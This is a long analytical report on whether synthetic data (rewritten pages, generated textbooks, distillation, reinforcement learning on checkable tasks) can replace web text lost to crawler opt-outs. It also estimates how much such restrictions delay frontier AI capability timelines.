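Synthetic data can replace most of the volume of text that opt-outs remove, and much of what a model would learn from that text about language and reasoning. But it can't supply facts recorded only on the closed sites. Most synthetic data is also made from human text, so when a site blocks crawlers, developers lose both its pages and the synthetic text they could have made by rewriting them.

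The term "synthetic data" covers four practices that need very different amounts of human text: rewriting web pages, generating new textbooks, training on a stronger model's outputs, and training on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Rewriting web pages

*Rephrasing the Web* (2024) introduced the method for pretraining. A model receives a web page with an instruction to restate it in another style, and the developer trains on the result alongside the original. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, describe how Nvidia did this for the best and worst pages in its English text from Common Crawl, about a fifth of the total:

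1. Three classifiers score each page, and the team sorts the pages into five levels of quality.
2. Software cuts the pages into segments, because the rewriting model leaves out detail when it receives long texts.
3. A model with 12 billion parameters rewrites the worst pages in the style of Wikipedia, which removes errors and clutter. It turns the best pages into several new forms, including question-and-answer pairs, condensed passages and lists of facts.
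4. Software discards incomplete or very short results and deletes stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version".

The team produced 1.5 trillion synthetic tokens from 451 billion tokens of the best text, or 3.4 for each original token. The finished dataset has 4.4 trillion human tokens and 1.9 trillion synthetic ones.

Each rewritten page starts from a human-written one, so if the sites that refuse crawlers hold 8% of the source text, losing them also removes about 8% of the possible rewrites. A developer can restore the volume by making more versions of the remaining pages or by rewriting pages it used to ignore. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that Nvidia later took the second approach and got 2.1 trillion new tokens from pages just below the top quality level.

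Rewriting a page doesn't get around a site's refusal, because the developer has to copy the page first. But rewritten copies made before the refusal may still circulate, and they are hard to trace because a search for runs of 50 identical words, like the one the Swiss team used, would miss most of them.

### Generating new textbooks

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study from Meta, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters for different audiences, often with exercises. They didn't give the model source pages to work from, but drew keywords at random from Common Crawl to get a range of topics. The chapters averaged about 450 tokens.

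Generating a synthetic textbook takes only a few words of human text per chapter, but the facts all come from what the generating model learned in pretraining. If a medical site was closed to that model, the textbook will lack whatever only that site reported, and the model may invent something in its place.

Generated textbooks may also add less than they seem to. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, compared a well-known collection of generated textbooks and stories with plain summaries of web pages. Models with 1 billion parameters averaged about 47% on 14 tests when trained with either, and 45.5% when trained on the same web text twice. Much of the benefit apparently comes from packing information more densely, which a developer can do with existing pages.

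### Training on a stronger model's outputs

A developer can also gather questions, have a stronger model answer them with worked steps, and train a weaker model to predict those answers. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an Nvidia dataset of this kind. Nvidia started with good mathematics and science material and used the Chinese models Qwen3 and DeepSeek to write harder questions with solutions. It also produced questions from undergraduate and graduate texts.

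Synthetic data draws on human text both as its starting material and through the stronger model's training data. Information from closed text can therefore reach a developer indirectly. If Qwen3 was trained on a newspaper's articles before the newspaper refused crawlers, its answers may contain some of the facts in them.

Training on a stronger model's output helps followers more than leaders, because the developer of the strongest model has no better model to learn from. It can also create legal obligations, as with the Nvidia dataset, where a developer who trains on it and distributes the resulting model must meet requirements in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

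### Practising tasks with checkable answers

The last practice is a form of reinforcement learning, and it depends least on new web pages:

1. The developer collects or builds tasks that a program can mark, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a coding task with tests.
2. The model attempts each task many times.
3. The program marks the attempts.
4. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely.

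The Kimi Team's report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes using synthetic data to train its model to work with software tools. The team simulated tools, tasks and users, and kept only the demonstrations that passed a check. For tasks with no single right answer, the model graded its own outputs against written criteria.

Once a model has tasks to practise on, it produces the rest of the training data itself by attempting them. It still has to succeed sometimes, and it gets that ability from pretraining on human text. Many tasks also begin as human work, such as exam questions or faults in real programs. If a programming forum refused access to its text, developers could therefore have fewer tasks, though a model could still practise each one just as often.

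### What rewritten text adds in experiments

Kang and colleagues trained models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. A frontier developer would probably see a smaller speed-up, because the web text in the comparison was unfiltered.

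*BeyondWeb* reports a similar gain for larger models. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40% synthetic text averaged 63.7% on the 14 tests, compared with 56.6% for one trained only on lightly filtered web text. A model that got its synthetic share from *Nemotron-CC* scored 61.1%. DatologyAI sells the method it was testing. It also rewrote better pages than those in the web-only comparison, so some of the lead may come from the choice of pages.

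A smaller experiment in the same report is closer to the situation of a developer who has lost text. Each model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 20 billion human tokens | 46.2 |
| Half of that text, read twice | 45.5 |
| Half of that text, plus a model's continuations of it | 46.2 |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4 |

Removing half the human text lowered the score by 0.7 points, and adding simple continuations restored it. However, the model that wrote the continuations had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so it could add knowledge from outside the experiment.

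Rewriting also works better than repetition for learning facts. The Kimi Team trained an early version of its model on Wikipedia text and tested it on SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts. The model scored 23.8% after ten passes over the original text and 28.9% after one pass over ten different rewrites. Even so, the team rewrote each of its other large collections at most twice, and it lists factual errors and the difficulty of rewriting at scale among the unsolved problems.

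When a model rewrites pages as training data, the instruction it is given matters more than its size. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) got their best results by turning pages into tables, mathematics problems, lists of questions and tutorials. A rewriting model with about 1 billion parameters was usually as good as one with 27 billion, even when the rewritten text was used to train models with 6.2 billion parameters.

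The team also tested rewritten versions of the low-quality pages that developers normally discard. Models trained only on high-quality pages averaged 11.8 on 12 tests, and replacing half of those pages with rewritten low-quality ones raised the average to 13.0. Developers discard most of what they crawl, so this source is much larger than the text that opt-outs remove.

Synthetic data can also improve specialised knowledge. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that adding synthetic legal datasets to the training of a smaller Nvidia model raised its average score on a set of legal questions from 64.6 to 74.7. Law is a favourable case because statutes and court decisions are usually public. The medical sites in the Swiss experiment may be harder to replace.

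### How much synthetic text is best?

Nearly every study finds that a mixture of real and synthetic text beats synthetic text alone, but the best proportions vary widely. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) fitted a formula that includes the compute spent on rewriting. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) varied the share of synthetic text in runs of about a trillion tokens.

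| Study | Parameters | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 100 million to 3 billion | About 30% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 60–80% |
| Roberts and colleagues | 22 billion | 32% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 billion | 12.5% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 6 billion | 25% |

The last figure may be too low, because 25% was the largest share tested for the bigger model.

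The disagreement comes partly from what each team measured. Niklaus and colleagues tested models mostly with questions, and their rewritten pages were full of questions and answers. Their synthetic text improved reading comprehension and factual knowledge but lowered common sense scores, which ordinary web pages restored. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary text, which gives question-and-answer pages less of an advantage.

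Roberts and colleagues found the same split within one study. The best share of synthetic data for predicting general text was 32% at 10^22 FLOP, up from under 10% at the smallest budget. For mathematics and code, the best share reached 100%. Their human text was FineWeb-Edu, which contains little code, while the rewriting model had trained on large collections of code and mathematics. A developer who already has those collections would gain less from the synthetic data.

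### Where the gains level off

Each additional rewrite of a page improves a model less than the one before. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, using a 300-million-parameter model and 200 million tokens of human-written text. With 32 rewrites of every page, the model did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much human-written text, and further rewrites seemed unlikely to help much.

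The 32 rewrites came to about 18 synthetic tokens for each human token, and together those 18 were worth only 0.48 of a human token. On average, a rewritten token was worth less than 3% of a fresh one. Joining all versions of a page into one long document raised the gain to 1.64 times, and inserting a model's explanations between the parts of each original page raised it to 1.80 times.

Even at the lowest of these gains, where a developer gets 1.48 times the value from its text, it could lose 32% of that text and break even, while the strictest legal scenario removes 7.2%.

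Gains from other kinds of synthetic text also level off. Roberts and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), in which gains from synthetic mathematics text levelled off near 300 billion tokens, and larger models needed fewer tokens. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) tried to teach an 8-billion-parameter model the contents of a fixed set of documents. The gains from existing methods levelled off even when a stronger model wrote the text.

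Researchers disagree about whether any of this works at frontier scale. Qin and colleagues fitted a formula for paraphrased text as well as for repeated text. The formula for paraphrased text implies that, at 20 tokens per parameter, unlimited paraphrasing adds at most 72% to the value of the original text for a model with 600 million parameters, but only about 3% for one with 7 billion. They conclude that paraphrasing is ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more, though that is more than ten times the size of the largest model they trained.

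Roberts and colleagues tested a much larger model and found that rewritten text helped. Their 22-billion-parameter model, trained on data that was 32% rewritten text, had an average error of 0.983 bits per byte, another measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens, all from human text, had an error of 1.061.

The two results conflict less than they seem. Roberts and colleagues averaged over 16 kinds of text, and a third of the improvement came from computer code. Most of the rest came from social media, forums and mixed web collections. On Wikipedia, research papers and ordinary web pages, the gain was at most 0.016, and on two web collections the model with rewrites was slightly worse. Qin and colleagues tested their models on the same kind of text they had trained on. Both studies suggest that rewriting adds little for large models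 in that case.

Roberts and colleagues also ran a stricter test with only 5 billion tokens of human text. For each model, they first trained a rewriter of the same size on those tokens, so that little outside knowledge could enter the rewrites, though they also used 1,000 pages rewritten by a stronger model to teach it to follow instructions. Models from 550 million to 3 billion parameters all reached a lower loss with these rewrites than with any number of passes over the human text alone.

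A developer can therefore get more out of its text without a better model to learn from. But the benefit depended on how scarce text was relative to compute. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites was 13% with enough compute for three passes over its text and 71% with enough for 24. A frontier developer making one or two passes is at the low end of that range, where rewriting helps less.

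### Can models trained on model output collapse?

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known warning about synthetic data in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Unusual content disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly repetitive and meaningless text.

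Rare content disappears partly by chance. Suppose one page in a million mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this exact frequency writes a million pages. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If none does, and the next model trains only on those pages, neither it nor its successors can learn about the disease.

Actual models lose rare content faster than this. They learn rare patterns imperfectly, and developers often set them to favour likely words, as Nvidia did for *Nemotron-CC*. Niklaus and colleagues saw an example of this when they asked Qwen3 to turn 10,000 pages into mathematics problems, and it began 7,619 of them with the same word. A model that followed instructions less closely wrote more varied problems and produced better training data, although many of its solutions were incomplete.

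The main reply is that developers do not throw away their human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data in each round with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the old data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.6 times its first-round level if the old data is kept. The page about the rare disease stays in the dataset, so every new model can learn from it. Shumailov and colleagues had already found only minor damage when they kept a tenth of the original text.

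Larger experiments mostly support the reply. Kang and colleagues found no decline from training on rewritten text, though some mixtures with generated textbooks followed the pattern that collapse theory predicts. They tested only one round of training on synthetic data, whereas the theory covers many rounds.

Opt-outs leave part of the risk in place because the reply depends on the dataset already containing the human text. That is true of old copies but not of articles that closed sites publish from now on. If a rare fact appears only in those articles, keeping the older text will not preserve it.

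### AI-written text already on the web

Developers also collect synthetic text accidentally, because people publish so much of it. Unlike a deliberate rewrite, this text is unlabeled, and its author may not have checked it against any source. Some researchers avoid the problem by using older pages. Roberts and colleagues kept only pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2023, when ChatGPT was new.

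A commercial developer that uses only web text from 2022 or earlier loses everything published since. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia rewrote pages collected as late as mid-2025, relying on classifiers to find the good ones. During training, the team discovered that the classifiers had mistakenly given high scores to some machine-translated advertisements and everyday conversations.

Opt-outs could raise the AI-written share of the new text developers can collect, since reputable news sites refuse crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. The effect is probably small, and growth in AI writing will matter much more. Suppose models write 30% of new web text and people write everything on the refusing sites. If those sites hold 8% of the text and a developer loses 65% of that, the AI-written share of what remains rises from 30% to about 32%.

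### What a trillion synthetic tokens costs

Niklaus and colleagues used about 14,700 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to generate 486 billion tokens, and they list the chip time behind three other datasets. *RePro* (2025) gives similar figures for several rewriting methods. The table scales these figures to a trillion tokens and converts them to costs, assuming a rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

| Method | H100 hours | Cost |
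|---|---|---|
| *RePro*, rewriter with 1 billion parameters | 10,000 | $30,000 |
| Niklaus and colleagues' dataset, 1.7 billion | 30,000 | $91,000 |
| SYNTH, specially trained generator | 50,000 | $150,000 |
| Cosmopedia, generated textbooks and stories | Over 400,000 | Over $1.2 million |
| REWIRE, 70 billion | 880,000 | $2.6 million |

At Reddit's price, licensing a trillion tokens would cost about $90 million, roughly a thousand times the cost in the table's second row. The most expensive method in the table costs only about as much as the invented pay-per-crawl price in *terms.txt*. Book licences cost far more than any of them.

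This price comparison undervalues licences, because licensed text brings new information while rewrites mostly rearrange what the developer already has. If each rewritten token is worth only 3% of a human one, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, producing the equivalent of a million human tokens costs about $3 rather than 9 cents. That is still far below Reddit's price, but the developer also has to train on all the extra tokens.

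Rewriting adds little to the computing bill of a large model. Roberts and colleagues calculate the total as:

C = 6ND + 4·M·S·D

As before, N is the model's size and D is the number of training tokens. M is the rewriter's size and S is the synthetic share of the text. For the example run with 900 billion parameters, a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter supplying 32% of the text would add less than 0.1% to the training compute. A rewriter as large as the model would add 21%.

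### Do restrictions push developers toward synthetic data?

The timing and amount of synthetic data suggest that opt-outs were not the main reason developers turned to it. Researchers trained models on generated stories and textbooks in the first half of 2023, before OpenAI announced GPTBot and the wave of bans began. Developers also did not make roughly enough synthetic data to replace the text they lost.

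The amount of synthetic data also exceeds what replacing closed text would require. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, for which the developers and their partners generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Opt-outs covering 8% of its training text would have removed about 1.4 trillion tokens.

The reasons developers give for using synthetic data mostly concern quality. The Kimi Team cites the "increasingly limited availability of high-quality human data" but does not attribute it to opt-outs. Su and colleagues wanted more text because filtering had removed about 90% of the data from two popular datasets. Filtering that strictly reduces the supply of text much more than website restrictions have.

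*BeyondWeb* adds that the web has too little conversational text, which chatbots need. In a sample of web pages, only 2.7% were conversational. Opening every closed site would not change this share much, since news articles and encyclopaedias are not conversations.

In experiments with no shortage of human text, Kang and colleagues and Roberts and colleagues both found that rewriting it still helped. This is the strongest evidence against restrictions being developers' main motive for rewriting. Rewriting costs $91,000 per trillion tokens, so developers would have reason to do it even if no site had opted out. If forecasters already assume that developers rewrite their text, they can count only the additional rewriting that opt-outs cause as a replacement for the closed text.

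Developers' spending on training material the web never contained supports the same conclusion. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, which hires skilled people to write and grade training examples, had earned more than $1 billion the year before. The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on simulated environments where models practise tasks. Either sum is several times the cost of licensing all the refused text in the example run at Reddit's price.

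In *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, 姚 (2026) attributes demand for traceable datasets partly to tighter regulation and partly to the shortage of good public text. The article reports that Snorkel AI, which combines experts' rules with generated examples, tripled its valuation to over $3.5 billion in a year.

China may be where closed text matters most. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content and English for nearly half. WeChat and Douyin, two of the country's largest platforms, do not share their data with outside developers, and publishers have begun to forbid AI training on their text. In June 2026 the government responded directly to the data shortage by announcing a plan to build national training datasets by 2028. However, the plan covers fields such as manufacturing and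 healthcare, where much of the material was never on public websites.

### What synthetic data cannot supply

The regional newspaper in the earlier example investigated a water company in 2022 and closed its site in 2025. A model with an old copy can turn the investigation into a timeline, a quiz or a tutorial on reading water-quality reports. If the newspaper reveals in 2026 that the company falsified its tests, rewrites of the old copy will not contain that fact. A model asked to write about the company might then produce a believable but wrong account.

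The same limit applies to observations that nobody else has published. A doctor may describe an unusual side effect on a closed medical forum, or a mechanic may explain which part of a new engine fails first. A model can sometimes guess such observations from general knowledge, but someone has to examine the patient or the engine to check the guess.

Tasks whose answers a computer can check are a partial exception, because a model can use them to produce knowledge that no human text contains. It can run a program to see what the program does, or prove a new theorem and have software check the proof. Closed programming and mathematics sites should therefore be easier to replace than closed newspapers.

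For everything else, developers still need people to record what happened. In a project 姚 describes, Snorkel AI and a New York cancer hospital built a system to identify patients with a certain type of cancer. Experts wrote eight rules for labelling records automatically, but the team still needed 3,200 hand-labelled real records to check and improve the rules. Mecka AI, which supplies data for humanoid robots, recruits ordinary people to wear sensors while they make coffee or repair machines.

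## How far do the restrictions move capability timelines?

Website restrictions probably delay frontier AI capabilities by days or weeks. If opt-outs applied even to stored copies, developers would run out of public text about a month sooner, and the largest models' capabilities would be delayed by less than that. A delay of several months would require a more drastic change, such as a ruling that every restrictive clause in a site's terms of service counts as an opt-out. These figures are this report's own calculations, which combine the losses in the three legal scenarios with Villalobos and colleagues' estimates of the stock of public text and the demand for it.

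### How much sooner would text run out?

In the median projection, a single training run needs the whole effective stock of public text in 2028. If developers lose a share r of that stock, a run needs only the remaining 1 − r to exhaust it, and demand reaches that level earlier. With demand growing by g orders of magnitude a year, the number of years is:

t = log10(1/(1 − r)) / g

A loss of 8% equals about five weeks of growth. The base-10 logarithm of 1/0.92 is 0.036, and dividing that by 0.38 orders of magnitude per year, the growth rate that Villalobos and colleagues estimate, gives 0.095 years.

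Restrictions cut the compute that developers can use before text runs out by a larger proportion than they cut the text itself. The text needed grows with the square root of compute, so if restrictions remove a fraction r of the text, developers run out at (1 − r)² of the original 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The table gives both results. Its first and third date columns use the ends of the researchers' 95% interval for the growth of demand.

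| Share of text lost | Demand grows 1.9× a year | 2.4× a year | 3.0× a year | Compute at exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 7 weeks sooner | 5 weeks | 4 weeks | 4.2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 25% | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months | 2.8 × 10^28 |
| 45% | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months | 1.5 × 10^28 |
| 90% | 3.7 years | 2.6 years | 2.1 years | 0.05 × 10^28 |

Opted-out sites supplied 8% of FineWeb-Edu's tokens. The 25% row is within the range Longpre and colleagues found for the largest sources. The 45% row is the share of C4 from sites with restrictive terms. The last row represents a law that would require permission for nearly everything.

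The shifts are small because demand grows exponentially. In the year before exhaustion, the largest dataset grows from 42% of the stock to all of it. Demand rises by about 1.7% a week, so it covers a gap of 8% in five weeks. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI estimates that training datasets grow by a factor of 2.7 a year, which would shorten the shifts in the middle column by about an eighth.

Growth in demand for human text could also slow. Epoch AI expects developers to move compute towards training for reasoning, which uses much less human text. If demand grew by only 50% a year, losing 8% of the text would make it run out eleven weeks sooner, but it would still run out much later than if demand grew faster.

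### Why an earlier date is not an equal delay

Developers who have used all the text can still improve a model by making it larger. The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. Suppose two developers each have 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028. One has the 400 trillion tokens that such a run needs, and the other has lost 45% of them.

The second developer ran out of text eight months before the first. It now trains a model 1.8 times as large on the text it has left. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, its predicted loss is 0.0002 higher, which is equivalent to having about 5% less compute. Training compute at the frontier grows four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, the second developer is about two weeks behind the first. A developer that had lost 90% of the text would have run out 2.6 years earlier but would be only about a year behind.

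The gap widens afterwards if compute keeps growing and text does not. A fair estimate of the delay should therefore look beyond the year of exhaustion. The calculation for the legal scenarios uses a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the scale that Epoch AI projects for 2030, and assumes that the stock has stayed at 400 trillion tokens:

1. Predict the loss of a model trained on all the text.
2. Remove the share that the developer loses, and find how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss by training a larger model.
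3. Convert the extra compute into time, assuming that compute grows fourfold a year.

If the developer loses 7.2% of the text, it needs 3.5% more compute, which takes about nine days of compute growth. At 2 × 10^30 FLOP, the most that Epoch AI thinks power supplies might allow by 2030, the delay would be six to seven weeks.

This calculation leaves out better algorithms, which would shorten the delays. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given performance by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Together with fourfold annual growth in compute, that would make effective compute grow tenfold a year and reduce every delay by about 40%.

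The scaling law is a larger source of error. The model in this example has about 5,000 times as many parameters as the largest model Hoffmann and colleagues trained to fit their formula. The newer formula from Xu and colleagues, in which a shortage of text hurts large models more, would probably give longer delays. The results are precise enough to distinguish a delay of days from one of years, but not a nine-day delay from a twenty-day one.

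### What the legal scenarios imply

The table applies this method to the three legal scenarios and the extreme case in which courts also treat restrictive terms of service as opt-outs. The last column assumes that substitutes replace half of the lost text.

| Scenario | Share of text lost | Text runs out sooner by | Delay without substitutes | Delay with half replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary opt-outs | 1.3–2.6% | 5–11 days | 1–3 days | About 1 day |
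| Binding for new crawling | 1.8–3.6% | 8–15 days | 2–4 days | 1–2 days |
| Binding for stored copies too | 7.2% | 1 month | 9 days | 4 days |
| Restrictive terms also count | 40% | 7 months | 4 months | 5 weeks |

Here, "substitutes" means rewritten text, licensed archives and other media. Training on the same text several times does not count, because the effective stock already includes its value.

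The compute needed to produce a substitute matters as well as the substitute's quality. Epoch AI considered a developer that uses a frontier model, reasoning step by step, to write the training text for its successor. Writing the text would take about as much compute as training on it. Replacing all human text this way would therefore double the compute needed for a run, an increase equal to six months of compute growth. Replacing only the 7.2% would add about 7% to the compute, twice what the developer would need to make up the loss with a larger model. Rewriting existing pages with a small model takes far less compute, so it is the more likely substitute.

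The share of text that developers lose affects the delay more than any other assumption in the table. Moving from voluntary opt-outs to the extreme case makes the delay at least 35 times longer. Replacing half of the lost text shortens it by a factor of two to three, and assuming fivefold growth in compute instead of fourfold shortens it by only 14%. Forecasters could therefore improve their estimates most by tracking whether courts apply opt-outs to old copies and what courts accept as an opt-out.

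All of these delays depend on text being scarce. Based on Kaplan's compute figure, a typical 2026 Claude model probably needed far less text than the web holds, so Anthropic could have replaced lost pages with others and trained on schedule. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may already need nearly as much text as the web holds.

Patel and Han estimate that frontier models are overtrained by as much as a hundredfold, which suggests that more developers could be near the limit of available text. At that ratio, even a run of 10^26 FLOP would process about 180 trillion tokens. But a developer that lost some text could overtrain less, so users might see higher prices before weaker models.

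Restrictions may also spread. Longpre and colleagues expected the restricted share of whole datasets to rise by 2–4 percentage points in a year. If that share rose by three points a year from 8% in 2025, it would reach 23% in 2030. Under the rule for stored copies, developers would then lose about 21% of the text, and the delay without substitutes would be about five weeks.

### What if the closed text is the best text?

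The main objection to these estimates is that they treat all tokens as equally useful. Newspapers, medical sites and technical forums refuse crawlers more often than most sites do, and a page from a medical encyclopaedia may teach a model more than a page of product reviews.

The 8% figure already allows for some of this, because it comes from FineWeb-Edu, which contains only pages that a classifier judged educational. Those pages still differ in what they teach. *SimpleQA Verified* started with a set of obscure-fact questions, 30.4% of which were sourced from publishers that had opted out. If closed text also contained 30.4% of such facts, it would hold about five times as many per token as open text.

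If closed text were five times as valuable per token as other text for every purpose, losing 7.2% of the tokens would remove about 28% of the total value. The delay would then grow from nine days to eight weeks in the stored-copies scenario, and would be one to two weeks with voluntary opt-outs. Five is probably too high for most abilities, because specialised publishers are best at supplying obscure facts. Small models trained without opted-out sites scored about the same on general tests as those trained with them.

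In Patel and Han's experiment with small models, better datasets raised compute efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model design raised it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. If a large part of the 12-fold gain came from sites that now refuse crawlers, losing those sites could greatly increase the compute needed to reach the same performance.

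Whether opt-outs threaten that gain depends on whether it came from more text or from better selection. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer datasets such as UltraFineWeb draw on the whole web and use classifiers trained to predict which pages will improve a model. The datasets differ in both size and selection method, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

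However, a run at the experiment's scale of 10^19 FLOP needs fewer than 6 billion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, so even the 2019 dataset held enough for one pass. Unless the models trained at a much higher ratio, more tokens could not have helped them much. Most of the gain probably came from choosing better pages out of a larger pool. A developer that loses 7.2% of the pool would have to choose pages slightly less strictly, but it would keep its classifiers and everything it had learned about using them.

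Pessimistic assumptions give a rough upper limit on the delay. If losing 7.2% of the pool also removed 7.2% of the 12-fold efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, efficiency would fall by a factor of 12^0.072, or 1.2. A developer would need about seven weeks of compute growth to make up for that. If closed text were also five times as valuable as other text, efficiency would fall by half, and the delay would be six months. The delay would be that long only if courts applied opt-outs to stored copies, nothing replaced the lost text, and frontier models gained as much from data quality as small ones do.

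Patel and Han doubt the last of these. Choosing pages carefully matters more for a small model, which can absorb little, than for a large one, which can learn from weaker pages without losing much. Very strict filtering would also leave so little text that a frontier developer would have to train on it dozens of times.

Villalobos and colleagues call the gains from data selection modest. They cite one study in which selection helped about as much as 20% more data, and another in which it helped less than tripling the data. Differences in method may partly explain why Patel and Han's 12-fold gain is so much larger. The earlier studies removed weaker pages from text that others had already filtered, while Patel and Han compared several generations of datasets. Patel and Han also scored their models mostly on multiple-choice questions, which may favour datasets selected for educational text.

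If large models do depend more on the amount of text than on its quality, the delays in the scenario table are the better guide for frontier forecasts. Patel and Han warn more broadly that data improvements could stall if synthetic text turns out to be a poor substitute, because there is a limit to how much developers can gain by selecting better text from a web of fixed size. In that case, opt-outs would slightly worsen an existing shortage that mainly had other causes.

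### How published forecasts treat data

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, Epoch AI treats the stock of text as a possible limit on training compute. In 2024 the largest known datasets held about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web held around 500 trillion, roughly 30 times as many. A developer that trained on all of it could also make its model 30 times larger, which would take 900 times the compute, or up to 8 × 10^28 FLOP. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it would reach that "data wall" in about five years. Including images, video and audio, and allowing for uncertainty about the stock, puts the limit between 6 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

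Epoch AI discusses copyright but does not reduce its estimate to account for it. It argues that individual authors would struggle to prove that a developer had used their work, while large publishers can sell licences. It therefore expects legal limits to have little effect on the volume of text, though they could affect the supply of books and reputable news more. Later measurements of opt-outs found a similar pattern.

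A forecaster could add opt-outs to this model by multiplying the stock by 1 − r. In the stored-copies scenario, the ceiling for text would fall from 8 × 10^28 to 6.9 × 10^28 FLOP, or less than six weeks of compute growth. This change would be hard to notice because the top of Epoch AI's range for all data is more than 3,000 times the bottom.

The data chapter of Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* does not mention opt-outs, but Epoch AI expects generated data to cover much of any shortage of human text. It cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training produced trillions of generated tokens from tens of millions of human ones. It also expects specialist data to become more valuable, especially hard problems with answers that are easy to check. Which sites opt out, such as a few programming forums or collections of exercises, could therefore matter more than how much of all text is opted out.

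*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has no separate input for data, so it would represent opt-outs as slower growth in effective compute. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, guesses that modelling data would lengthen his timelines a little, mainly where synthetic data is unreliable.

The group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), uses newer evidence. It starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration, and from this the forecasters calculate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. They all expect that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

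Their summary describes six forecasting methods, including extrapolations of AI's research skill, of how much AI speeds up employees' work, and of the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. It does not list data supply or opt-outs as inputs to any of them.

Extrapolations like these already include the effect of past restrictions. Anthropic reached its current pace while publishers were blocking its crawlers, so any slowdown from those blocks is part of the trend. A forecaster who subtracted the effect of today's opt-outs from the result would count it twice. There would be reason to adjust the forecast only if restrictions grew faster than before, or if a legal change took away stored copies.

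A simpler model from the same group shows how small that adjustment would be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates the speed-up that AI gives programmers. In Daniel Kokotajlo's version, AI doubled programmers' speed in August 2026, and the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. Coding is fully automated when the speed-up reaches 20 times. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, putting full automation in May 2028.

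Opt-outs would delay that date by nine days if they made each doubling take about two days longer, and by eight weeks if they made it take about 13 days longer. The doubling time is uncertain by much more than 13 days. Surveys of Anthropic's employees imply about three and a half months, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly because other researchers thought progress was slower.

The forecasters' dates also differ by far more than opt-outs are likely to move them. In August 2026 their median dates for full automation of coding were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter.

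### Who loses the most time?

The restrictions threaten leading laboratories least, because these laboratories hold old copies of web data and can pay for licences. In *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?*, Jones (2024) quotes the view that nobody at the large AI companies is panicking. The remark is two years old, but developers have since found more substitutes for web data. Leading laboratories are also the only ones whose training runs come close to using all the text on the web, so the delays in the scenario table apply mainly to them.

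With voluntary opt-outs, a new entrant that relies on public archives would lose about 2.5–3.4% of all tokens, compared with 1.3–2.6% for an established developer. By the same formula, this difference amounts to only a day or two. A bigger disadvantage is that Common Crawl holds only about a quarter of the text on the indexed web. Even if no site had opted out, a company limited to Common Crawl would run out of text about a year and a half before one with access to the whole indexed web, and opt-outs make that gap harder to close.

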